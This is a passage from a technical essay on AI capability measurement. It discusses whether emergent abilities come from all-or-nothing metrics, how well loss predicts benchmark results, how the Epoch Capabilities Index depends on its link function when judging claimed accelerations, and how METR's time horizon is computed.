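The probability of getting a single token right is then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. This rule is called exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of credit is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α).

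If the marker counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about L(1 − p). The table compares the two metrics for ten-token answers.

| Accuracy per token, p | Expected errors, 10(1 − p) | Exact match, p^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 removes one error per answer, as does raising it from 0.80 to 0.90, but exact match gains only half a percentage point in the first case and 24 points in the second. Longer answers make the curve steeper. With 100 tokens, exact match is below 1% at p = 0.95 and 37% at p = 0.99.

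### Tests on language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each answer, and found that the models improved steadily with size. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to it, as the formulas predict. Since the outputs were identical, the difference in shape can only have come from the scoring.

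For models from companies other than OpenAI, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, and two of those 4 accounted for more than 92% of the cases. These two were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

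The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it lacks a base rate. If contributors chose those two metrics for nearly all tasks, nearly all emergent cases would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. Comparing metrics on the same tasks avoids this problem. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored the model with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

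Researchers have also created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities. As they enlarged networks that compress and reconstruct images, the average error fell smoothly. When they counted only images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten digits and letters improved gradually when scored on single images, but their scores jumped when they got credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly.

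These experiments show that a metric can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Two scorings of the same outputs

In the simple model, exact match and expected errors rank all AI models in the same order. If e is the expected number of errors, then p = 1 − e/L, so exact match equals (1 − e/L)^L. Exact match falls continuously and strictly as e rises, so each value of one metric corresponds to exactly one value of the other, and a higher exact match always means fewer expected errors. We therefore can't use the order of the models to decide which curve is real, because we can rescale any continuous rising curve into a straight line without changing the order.

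Neither metric shows whether arithmetic ability itself improved smoothly or jumped. There is no more reason to treat errors per answer as the measure of that ability than the share of perfect answers, though Schaeffer and colleagues describe exact match as deforming a smooth underlying improvement. "Exact match rose from 11% to 35%" and "errors fell from two per answer to one" are both meaningful, and both can be true of the same pair of models. "Ability jumped" would need evidence about the size of the steps in ability, which neither metric provides. Even the exact-match curve is steep rather than broken, since p^L is continuous.

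In practice errors are not independent, so the two metrics can rank models differently. Suppose two models each give ten answers of ten digits. Model A gets one digit wrong in every answer. Model B gets six digits wrong in each of two answers and makes no other mistakes.

| | Wrong digits | Errors per answer | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 1.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Model B | 12 | 1.2 | 8 of 10 |

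A scores better on edit distance, and B scores better on exact match. The formula p^L predicts 35% perfect answers for A and 28% for B, so it gets even the order wrong. The choice of metric depends on how the answers will be used. An editor who has to correct every wrong digit has less work with A, but a bank that needs fully correct account numbers gets eight from B and none from A.

Allowing repeated attempts can also change which of two models scores higher. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose model C always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model D has a one in ten chance on every attempt at every problem. C leads by 50% to 10% with one attempt per problem, but after a hundred independent attempts at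 each, C still solves 50% and D solves almost all of them. Someone who can easily check answers and try again would prefer D.

### Too few test items

A small test can produce a jump under any metric, because it may not detect low success rates. In the table above, a model with p = 0.50 answers about one question in a thousand correctly. On a 100-question test, it would score zero about nine times in ten, just like a model with no ability. Testers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions in their 2023 study, every version of GPT-3 scored above chance, even on exact match.

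Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured much lower success rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by sampling repeatedly. They had a model attempt each task until it succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice, then divided that number by the number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per task, they could detect success rates near 1 in 100,000. Among small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test, success rates rose steadily with size.

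Hu and colleagues objected to changing the metric, because a smoother substitute does not explain a sudden rise in the success rate that people care about. They kept that success rate and derived nearly the same formula as above, success ≈ exp(−cN^(−α)), so log(−log(success)) is linear in log N. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the line to the smaller ones, and predicted the largest model's score on a programming benchmark to within 0.05%. Many rescalings would straighten the past data, but this one came from a theory about loss and then correctly predicted a larger model's result.

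Their method does not yet work for multiple-choice tests. Guessing among four options already gives 25%, and the noise from guessing hides small improvements.

### When the abrupt metric is the one that matters

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied to the critics that exact match is often what people want. The answer to 15 + 23 should be 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to measure whether the model can add. This is right for many uses. For example, someone who runs a program without reading it needs it to work, however many of its tokens are correct. In such cases, the steep curve accurately shows how often the model succeeds.

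Wei also pointed to tasks on which scores jump even under metrics that give partial credit. In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues had rescored three text-generation tasks with such metrics, and the scores rose sharply at the same model size as exact match did. But partial credit does not guarantee gradual change. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated a version of ROUGE, a partial-credit metric that compares word sequences, and it fell steeply as the error rate per token went from 0.05 to 0.1.

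On six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss on the correct answers fell even among models that scored near chance, which fits Schaeffer's view that harsh scoring hides progress. But on one of these tasks, converting phonetic spelling into ordinary spelling, the loss itself had a large kink at the model size where the scores rose sharply. The derivation of p^L assumes that loss falls smoothly, so it cannot explain this kink.

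Another objection was that the curves would look smooth if researchers tested enough model sizes. Wei accepted that one extra parameter would not lift a model from 50% to 90%, but researchers still could not predict the rise from the flat results below the threshold. Wei noted that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, while some abilities are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

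### Smooth is not the same as predictable

That contrast is about predictability, which depends on whether a forecast made from smaller models matches the results of larger ones. Such a forecast can succeed or fail whether or not the curve is smooth on a particular scale.

A steep curve can be predictable. If we know the length of the answers and can forecast p, we can use the formula to predict exact match, even where the curve is steep. But steepness magnifies errors in the forecast. Suppose we expect p to be 0.95, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97. For ten-token answers, exact match could then be anywhere from 48% to 74%, which is imprecise but still useful. For 100-token answers, the range is 0.07% to 4.8%, almost a seventyfold difference.

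Forecasts can also fail when the curve is smooth. Hu and colleagues found that success on several tasks rose smoothly but accelerated more than their formula allows, a pattern they called accelerated emergence. Extending the trend from the small models would have underestimated the success of larger ones.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) showed why performance on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast. Scoring starts from the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Converting this to a probability preserves the order of the models. The next step divides by the total probability of all the options, which can change the order because it brings in the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads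 the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, giving each 0.2, but incorrectly if it gives all 0.6 to one of them.

The researchers then measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm, but for only about 40% after the division. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the higher correlations, even though that score is continuous. So a metric that removes a jump may be no easier to forecast.

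### Forecasting task results from loss

Loss on ordinary text falls so regularly that many researchers have tried to forecast task results from it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text. On 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss performed similarly whatever their size. On four of these, made up of exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

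On the exam questions, the probability of the correct answer also stayed flat before rising, so all-or-nothing marking did not create the threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues warned that this does not necessarily mean better performance on the task. For instance, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.25 and one wrong option 0.75 has a Brier score of 1.125. If it spreads its probability evenly over four options, the score improves to 0.75, although the correct option still gets only 0.25. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA may have come from this effect.

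*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports similar thresholds in small models, where an ability appears at about the same loss across model sizes. A developer who knows such a threshold can use loss to tell when a similar model is about to reach it. But the developer can't locate the threshold from models that have not reached it, so Wei's point about forecasting still holds.

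These regularities weaken when the data changes. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) finds that publicly available models with the same loss can differ on exam and reasoning benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a simple, predictable trend in only 18 (39%). On the other tasks, scores were too noisy to show a trend, rose suddenly, fell as the loss improved, or changed direction. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring loss on a different collection of text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a task.

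In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) sum up earlier research by saying that a careful choice of metric removes some irregular trends but not all. They rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal. Their own experiments show that poor tuning can hide a regular trend even in the loss. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no trend when they tried 4 training configurations at each size, and an accurate one when they tried 256.

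*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that task results plotted against loss fell on a single curve for models of different sizes and for several ways of stretching limited training data. But for benchmarks on which the models scored near chance, the researchers replaced the success rate with the loss on the reference answer. The result for those benchmarks is therefore that one kind of loss predicts another, which doesn't show when models will start to succeed.

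General loss predicts a model's performance less well after further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models with lower loss after pretraining did worse on reasoning tasks when trained further on such tasks. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. The models' ranking by loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with their benchmark ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers then built a measure from each model's predictions on worked solutions, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top guesses. This raised the correlation to 0.81. In a separate test, similar measures roughly halved forecast error over an 18-fold increase in compute.

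In the 2025 study of pass-at-k, Schaeffer and colleagues could use compute to forecast the largest model's results on school mathematics problems only if they had already tested models within about a factor of 100 of its compute. A formula based on the probability of a reference solution stayed stable when they fitted it to models using up to about 100,000 times less compute, but its forecasts were not more accurate overall.

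### Variation between training runs

Most published curves use one training run for each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with 200 random seeds at each size, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. The seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Depending on the seed, the same series of sizes could produce a gradual curve or a jump. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

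Suppose the chance that a model learns a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes. Someone who trains one model at each size might see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the skill requires the third size. Someone else using the same method might see the skill appear at the second size, or appear and then vanish. The success rate averaged over many training runs would rise by about 20 percentage points with each size.

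The two groups remained separate when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the worst loss on any token. The researchers also took a language model with 500 million parameters, reset its final layers at random 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With a model three times as large, every copy scored around that level or above.

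In a third experiment, models had to turn statements into questions. Most six-layer models scored 100% on the hardest cases, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, so intermediate scores are possible, and no continuous rescaling could close the gap between the two groups of six-layer models.

The addition experiment did contain a threshold. No model with fewer than three layers learned to handle longer numbers well, and at three layers highly successful runs appeared abruptly. Larger models were needed before most runs succeeded, so a plot with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that models of that size cannot learn a dangerous skill, and a developer's forecast should include the probability that the next run will produce a model that has it. Nobody has measured this probability for the largest models,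 because training such a model hundreds of times would cost too much.

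## Where a capability index gets its intervals

A single benchmark can distinguish two models only if its tasks are neither too hard nor too easy for them. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, from easy to hard, into one number per model. People then use the gaps between those numbers to argue that progress has sped up or that one release was an unusually large improvement. Such claims need an interval scale, which combining benchmarks doesn't by itself provide.

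### From many scores to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI publishes and updates. They adapted it from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

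C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b, also called discrimination, sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The link function σ turns the gap between capability and difficulty, scaled by α_b, into a score. Here σ is the logistic curve, an S shape that is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Rearranging the formula gives α_b(C_m − D_b) = ln(score/(1 − score)), the logarithm of the odds of success.

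One model's results can show the difference in difficulty between two benchmarks. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142 and scores 78% on a mock mathematics competition but 19% on FrontierMath. The fit therefore puts the competition's difficulty below 142 and FrontierMath's above it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the slopes of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08.

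Capabilities, difficulties and slopes can't be observed directly, so they have to be estimated together from the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to match the predicted scores to the real ones as closely as possible, with a small penalty on large values. Models that took both easy and hard benchmarks put those benchmarks on the same scale, and benchmarks that both old and new models took do the same for the model generations. The fit uses no release dates or training compute, so it doesn't build in any trend over time.

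The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the gaps between them stay the same. So does dividing them all by 10 and multiplying every slope by 10. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit and rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the original scale they scored 1.81 and 2.65. "GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is therefore not meaningful, since the original scores would make it 46%.

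The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an interval scale, with only its zero point and unit left to choice, only if its formula is right. Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. Under the formula, a ten-point rise from any starting score multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML.

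Equal gains on the index may not seem equally impressive. When Ho and colleagues included older data, they estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by the later step. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step less striking, or that sparse data had distorted the older estimates.

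### How the link function sets the gaps

Consider three models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. The table shows how far apart five link functions place them.

| Link function | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Probit | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
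| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |

The probit link uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The complementary log-log link rises slowly from 0% and approaches 100% quickly, and the log-log link is its mirror image. Only the last column can be compared across rows, because each link has its own unit. The scores are the same in every row, but the strongest model's lead over the middle one can be 1.4 or 2.7 times the middle one's lead over the weakest, depending on the link.

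More testing on this benchmark would not show which row is right. Let h be any continuous, strictly increasing function. If we replace every capability C with h(C) and use a new link function that first undoes h, every predicted score stays the same. We used the same argument to straighten any rising trajectory, but there we applied it to time instead of ability.

The links differ most near the ends of the scale, where the best models often score. A gain from 90% to 98% is 0.77 times as large as a gain from 50% to 90% under the logistic link, 0.60 times under the probit, and 0.44 times under the complementary log-log.

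### When the data can choose a link

Scores from several benchmarks can be evidence for one link over another if we assume that the benchmarks all share the same curve and differ only in its centre and width. With the right link, converted scores on one benchmark would then form a straight line when plotted against converted scores on any other. Suppose the three models also take a harder benchmark, and the weaker two score 12% and 27%. The logistic link predicts 73% for the strongest model, the probit and complementary log-log links both predict 68%, and the straight line predicts 52%. The strongest model's actual score is evidence for whichever link gave the closest prediction.

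The evidence is too weak to choose between links. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two links predicted held-out scores about equally well, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is twice the difference between the logistic and probit predictions in the example. Averaging over many comparisons could reduce this noise somewhat, but scores near 0% or 100% help little, and the newest benchmarks have few other scores. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks for this reason.

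There is also little reason to expect different benchmarks to follow the same curve. Item response theory usually models single questions, but the index treats a whole benchmark as one item because many developers publish only average scores. A benchmark might have half its questions at difficulty −3 and half at difficulty 3, with every question following a logistic curve with a slope of 1. Its average score would then rise by 10 percentage points as capability rises from −1 to 1, but by 23 points as capability rises from 2 to 4. The benchmark's curve is relatively flat near 50%, where a logistic curve is steepest.

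If each benchmark can have its own increasing curve, no amount of data of this kind can determine the gaps, because we can replace C by h(C) and undo h inside every curve without changing any predictions.

### Intervals without an assumed link

The best argument for real intervals starts from a simpler model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. In his model all questions have the same slope, so the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. A test-taker who is one unit more able than another has 2.7 times the odds of success on every question. Any set of questions should therefore give the same gap between two test-takers, apart from random error.

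Rasch still assumed a logistic curve. Luce and Tukey (1964) proved in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement*, without assuming one, that if two attributes jointly produce a result, the order of the results can be enough to put both attributes on interval scales.

For example, suppose three models are tested on two benchmarks with equal slopes. Model Q scores 30% on the harder benchmark, the same as model P on the easier one, so Q's lead over P equals the difference in difficulty. Model R scores 55% on the harder benchmark, the same as Q on the easier one, so R's lead over Q equals that difference too. The two leads are therefore equal, whatever the link function. If a different pair of benchmarks gave unequal leads, no single set of gaps between the models would fit both pairs.

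Luce and Tukey stated such tests as cancellation conditions. The best-known one compares three models on three benchmarks. If P does at least as well on benchmark 2 as Q does on benchmark 1, and Q does at least as well on benchmark 3 as R does on benchmark 2, then P must do at least as well on benchmark 3 as R does on benchmark 1. Writing the first two comparisons as inequalities between differences and adding them gives the third:

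C_P − D₂ ≥ C_Q − D₁ and C_Q − D₃ ≥ C_R − D₂, so C_P − D₃ ≥ C_R − D₁.

These scores break the rule:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Model Q | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| Model R | 50% | 30% | 20% |

P's 70% on benchmark 2 is higher than Q's 65% on benchmark 1, and Q's 35% on benchmark 3 is higher than R's 30% on benchmark 2. In any equal-slope model, whatever its link function, these two results imply that P scores higher on benchmark 3 than R does on benchmark 1. But P scores 45% there and R scores 50%, so no such model can reproduce the results. We couldn't detect this problem from rankings alone, because the models rank in the same order on every benchmark. If the cancellation conditions do hold, and the steps in ability and difficulty are fine enough to meet some further technical conditions, then the gaps in ability are real and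 we can discover the link function from the data.

This argument does not apply to the current ECI, because its benchmarks have different slopes. According to Epoch AI's formula, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore harder for the first model and WeirdML is harder for the second, which could not happen if the slopes were equal. Researchers could select questions with nearly equal slopes and test whether they meet the cancellation conditions. If they do, an index built from them would measure differences in the ability to answer those questions.

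### Michell's challenge

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that researchers in psychometrics, the measurement of mental attributes, need evidence that an ability is quantitative before they build an instrument to measure it. An ability is quantitative if differences in it have relative sizes. This hypothesis about people could be false, but in Michell's account, most psychologists assume it, fit a model that places people on a number line, and treat the result as measurement. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he called the field's failure to test the hypothesis pathological.

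His challenge applies to the ECI with little change. A good fit shows that one number per model summarizes many scores well, but it doesn't settle how large the gaps between models are, because the cut-off straight line fits about as well as the logistic curve and implies different gaps.

Michell also found that, oddly, less reliable performance seems to yield a stronger scale in the Rasch model. In the earlier benchmark with five difficulty bands, each model solved everything up to some band and nothing beyond it, so the results establish only an order. If the models start making random slips, the Rasch model can produce gaps between them. Defenders reply that a probability of success carries more information than a pass or a fail. This reply works better for AI than for people, because testers can give a model the same question hundreds of times and estimate the probability directly. But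 developers can also change how random a model's answers are, which might change the gaps without changing what the model knows.

The Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken offered a cautious alternative in 1971. His method still assumes that there is one ability and that more of it never makes success on a question less likely, but it lets each question have its own curve relating ability to the chance of success. It can rank test-takers but can't measure the gaps between them.

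For AI models, even the ranking is less secure than this suggests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Adding more programming benchmarks could therefore move Claude models above Gemini models that now rank higher.

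### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The main claim that depends on the ECI's intervals is that progress became nearly twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines fit best with the break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, 90% of the ratios fell between 1.3 and 3.1, and the break fell anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

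Ho and colleagues had found a break in the same month with a ratio of 1.95. However, in simulated data with steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a fuller defence. It fits eight kinds of curve to earlier models and compares how well they predict the results of later ones on four measures: the ECI, a mathematics index, a WeirdML index and the logarithm of the time horizon. All but WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines usually described the data best, with the steeper line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the rise at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for earlier record-setting models that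 were not reasoning models.

This is good evidence that something changed. Fitting curves only to earlier data guards against choosing a shape in hindsight, and the mathematics index avoids the problem with averages by using individual questions. But the two extra indexes also use a logistic link, and the time horizon enters as a logarithm, so the cross-checks don't test whether the acceleration depends on those choices.

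Developers have also concentrated reinforcement learning in the areas that the mathematics and time-horizon results come from, because a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI acknowledges that other abilities may not have sped up as much. It suggests that WeirdML may differ because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and because only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

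Critics have also argued that the fit may exaggerate gains on newer benchmarks relative to gains on older ones. Benchmarks released since 2024 have fitted slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, but the fit's penalty on large values holds the slopes down. Without the penalty, the newer slopes come out about twice as steep. A steeper slope turns the same rise in score into fewer index points, so if two is the true figure, the fit could exaggerate gains on newer benchmarks by up to a third relative to older ones. Correcting for that much would reduce the ratio of 1.85 to about 1.4. This is a rough upper limit on the correction, since slopes estimated without a penalty are noisier.

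Newer benchmarks also contain more mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers built reasoning models to improve. Part of the rise may therefore reflect a change in what the index measures.

Another criticism is that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. Ranks are a poor measure of progress, because a developer could make them rise faster just by releasing many small improvements. The correlation shows that most of the visible pattern would remain if we discarded the gaps between scores, but it doesn't show whether progress sped up. A line whose slope doubles halfway along has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line, so the index could easily contain an acceleration of the claimed size and still correlate this closely with the ranking.

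Splitting Epoch AI's September data by company weakens the claim more. For each company, the table lists its first model in those data (the strongest, if it released several that day), its best model as of the end of May 2024, and its best as of August 2026.

| Company | Points a year, first to second model | Points a year, second to third model | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 16.9 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 Pro |
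| Anthropic | 11.0 | 15.8 | Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus, Claude Fable 5 |
| Google | 12.5 | 13.3 | PaLM 2-L, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash |

Only OpenAI shows a sharp acceleration. GPT-4 was so far ahead in March 2023 that rivals could improve quickly for a year without raising the top score much, while OpenAI's own releases barely improved. These rates are rough, because each compares only two models and the early scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for PaLM 2-L alone spans 21 points. Starting instead from Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in December 2023, would put Google's earlier rate at about 24 points a year.

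The older data that Epoch AI used for its first estimate fit this account. The record rose from 109 in mid-December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year, then by less than 2 points over the next 13 months. A fast period, a pause and another fast period would also make two joined lines fit better than one. If that happened, the pace after April 2024 was partly a return to an earlier rate. The early scores are too uncertain to confirm this, but it is at least as plausible as a permanent change of pace.

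### The steeper slope at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, this version combines internal and external benchmarks. Its values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its trend had become steeper with Claude Mythos Preview. If the trend line is broken at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it is broken at Claude Opus 4.6, the next major model, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3.

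The gap between those factors shows how little data there was after the break. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6. If it had announced the same model a month later, a line between the two models would have been a third less steep. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the older trend. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

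Epoch AI's public data, which do not include Mythos Preview, show no similar bend. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, about half a point above the straight line for reasoning models. The choice of models also affects results from Anthropic's index. METR, which evaluates AI models, used that index in a November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Globaia reports that METR got a higher figure than Anthropic did mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.

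A different link function could also change Anthropic's factor considerably. If Mythos Preview scored near the top of many benchmarks, its lead would depend on the part of the curve where link functions differ most.

### What another link would change

A different link shared by all benchmarks would probably not remove the 2024 acceleration. It would distort the gaps within each benchmark in the same way, and because benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, these distortions would partly cancel out over a long stretch of the index. But the record rose by only 27 points between April 2024 and the end of 2025, and scores on a single benchmark can take 13 to 35 points to go from 20% to 80%. The rise covers the range of only one or two benchmarks, so some distortion would remain.

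The trend would be straight only if each point above about 127 counted as 0.54 of a point below it. In the example with scores of 27%, 50% and 88%, switching from the logistic link to the complementary log-log shrinks the upper gap by about 30% relative to the lower one. That is not enough, though it would be if the true ratio were near 1.3, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. A change in the shape of the curves from easier benchmarks to harder ones could remove an acceleration of any size.

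| Claim | Another link shared by all benchmarks | A separate curve for each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The best models of 2026 are more capable than those of 2024 | Survives | Survives |
| Google matched GPT-4 about 14 months after its release | Survives, unless the models are nearly tied | Survives, unless the models are nearly tied |
| Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's earlier models | Survives | Survives |
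| Progress sped up around April 2024 | Probably survives | Does not survive |
| Progress became 90% faster | The figure changes | Does not survive |
| Reasoning models improve more than twice as fast as earlier ones | The figure changes | Does not survive |
| Anthropic's slope rose 4.3-fold | The figure changes | Does not survive |

Epoch AI could check the middle column quickly by repeating the original fit with several links, since that fit takes only a few seconds to run. Fitting each model only to benchmarks that existed before its release would also test the objection about newer benchmarks. The last column requires a different kind of evidence, such as a set of questions that passes the cancellation tests.

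## Scales with units taken from people

The distances between scores on a capability index depend on an assumed curve. Other researchers have looked for a unit outside AI, based on how long people take to do the same work or how many people can do it. The best-known result is METR's time horizon, which is measured in minutes and hours.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a computer can check. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four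 hours has a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here σ is the logistic curve used in the ECI, with the logarithm of h in place of a model's capability and the logarithm of t in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The predicted odds of success are (h/t)^α.

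GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures give an α of about 0.8 when the curve uses natural logarithms. The curve predicts a success rate of 64% on tasks half as long as the 50% horizon and 36% on tasks twice as long.

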